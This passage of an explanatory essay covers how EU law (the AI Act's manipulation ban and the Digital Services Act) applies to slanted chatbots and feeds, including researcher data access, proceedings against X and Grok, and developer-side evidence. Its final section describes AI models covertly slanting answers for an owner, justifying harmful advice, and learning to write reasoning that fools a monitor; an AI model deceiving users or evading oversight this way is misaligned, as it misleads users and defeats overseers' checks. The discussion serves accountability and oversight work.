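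| The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | A changed opinion is not enough, and a user given real reasons may be better informed |
| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Nobody can observe what a user would have decided without the answers |
| This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | A lost pension is easier to classify as harm than a changed vote |

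The second element covers manipulative and deceptive techniques only if they are purposeful, so a regulator would still have to show intent for these techniques, even though the words "aim or effect" suggest that effect alone is enough. A slant that a model picked up by accident in training might not be covered.

There is some hope of checking the fourth element, because the ban also covers effects on groups. Randomly assigning people to two versions of a chatbot could reveal those effects, as it did with X's feeds. The company can run such an experiment on millions of users, while outsiders have to recruit and pay participants and need access to both versions.

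The ban covers some kinds of manipulation much better than it covers political slant. A shopping assistant that hides subscription costs to get people to overspend could meet all five elements, and the victims would have bank statements showing their losses. The May edit would probably not meet them, because it was conspicuous and it is hard to name a decision it caused.

### Feeds without profiling, and data for researchers

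The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, offer a feed that does not use profiling, and give researchers data. These duties apply even without proof that anyone was manipulated. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Hardly anyone seems to use the feed without profiling. An EU official said 0.2% of TikTok users choose it, according to *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report from mitk.am. The option may still help people who never select it, because researchers can compare the two feeds, as they did on X.

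Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, eligible researchers can get publicly accessible data from platforms. Vetted researchers can also request internal data, under rules the European Commission set out in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). In May 2026, officials were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests for internal data.

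Access to public data can be much more limited than it seems. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe how they tested the official research tools of Instagram and TikTok. They created test accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts. Then they requested the same posts through the research tools.

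- Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts, because it covered only accounts with enough followers.
- Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and for political posts the rate was roughly double.
- TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sent along with the posts. The missing ones included moderation labels and signs that the platform had pushed a post down the feed.

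The gaps in the official tools are worst in the data an auditor most needs. If a platform briefly promoted a post and then removed it, the tools would show little trace of it. Bekavac and Palmieri could find the gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw and could check the official data against it.

These rules also fit chatbots less well than they fit feeds. Anyone can see Grok's replies under posts on X, so researchers have a good case for access to them. Its private conversations are not public data, and careful manipulation would be easier to hide in them.

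### The proceedings against X

The Commission opened its first formal proceedings against X under the DSA in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the law. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* lists three grounds: X had used deceptive design in its paid blue checkmarks, breached its transparency obligations and denied researchers access to public data. The denial of access accounted for €40 million of the fine. X had made it hard for researchers to qualify, reviewed their applications slowly, limited how much data they could collect and barred them from collecting it themselves.

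X appealed in February 2026, but it also moved to comply. In July the European Commission accepted X's plan to widen researchers' access and improve its public archive of advertisements. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) acknowledges that the Board for Digital Services, which the Commission consulted, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. X then had six months to carry it out, followed by an independent audit.

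Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that the plan will produce useful data. X promised "appropriate volumes" without saying how much that is. It also agreed to tell eligible researchers that its terms do not forbid them to collect public data automatically, but it did not rule out blocking them by technical means. Much depends on whether the auditor compares what researchers receive with what users see, or only checks that X has an application form, which would reveal little.

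In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the appeal on the side of X and Musk. It accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws to protect its citizens, and that it had plenty of evidence for the court.

The fine was about checkmarks, advertisements and data. The Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026, after X users had got the chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before building Grok into the platform. On the same day, the Commission widened its older inquiry into X's recommender systems to include X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" (quoted in CGTN, *EU investigates Grok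 and X's recommender systems*, 2026). The recommender inquiry matters more for slanted information than the image inquiry does, because if the same model family both answers users' questions and ranks their posts, an owner can influence both by changing one system.

Neither case had produced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) then described the investigation of Grok as a test of the whole law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its services without assessing Grok in any of them. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If platforms can decide for themselves which systems count, an owner can leave out the one that most needs scrutiny.

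Vergnolle worries that if regulators can't act effectively on child sexual abuse images, which are plainly illegal, they have little chance with disinformation or addictive design. Slanted answers would be harder still, because people don't agree on what a neutral answer looks like. But the DSA requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and a regulator can establish that X's reports omitted Grok just by reading them.

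In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. According to mitk.am, this was the first time the Commission had focused on a platform's recommender system as a breach of the act. TikTok says the Commission has misrepresented how its platform works. Asked whether such rabbit holes contribute to radicalisation, an official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. A case about political opinions would therefore start from weaker evidence.

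Few cases have ended in fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German report from December 2026, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fines against X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress. The Commission responds to critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to get companies to improve their services.

### What only the developer can see

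xAI could date the edit of 14 May almost to the minute because it had records of changes to the prompt. Outsiders could only see that the replies had become strange. A developer can also examine the training data, the reward signals, the results of internal experiments and the full range of users' conversations. It can run two versions of a model on the same million questions overnight, so the 1,560 answers that outsiders struggle to collect cost it almost nothing.

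Many chatbots also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can have another AI system check this text for signs of a hidden aim. If a model has instructions to favour its owner, its answer might look balanced while its reasoning includes a plan to leave out a damaging report. A monitor that read the reasoning would catch this without comparing versions.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A model can justify harmful advice as good for the user, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor and still give the same answers. A preference that training has built into the model may not appear in its reasoning at all.

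Even perfect monitoring protects users only from slants that the developer doesn't want. If the owner ordered the slant, the monitoring results go to the person responsible for it. The company can then say nothing, or publish an explanation that nobody outside can check.

An owner who wanted to be believed could give some of this evidence to someone he doesn't control. For example, he could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the system prompt and the model files each time they changed. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but almost any change to the file produces a different code. In a later dispute, inspectors could ask for the files and confirm that they matched the codes from that date. This would prevent the company from secretly altering its records, though inspectors would still need to verify that the registered files were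 the ones it was running.

Inspectors would then have to find the slant in the files. They could read a slant written into a prompt, but a model's behaviour is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. To find a slant there, they would have to question the old and new versions and compare the answers. They could do this in days, because they would have both versions and could ask as many questions as they liked.
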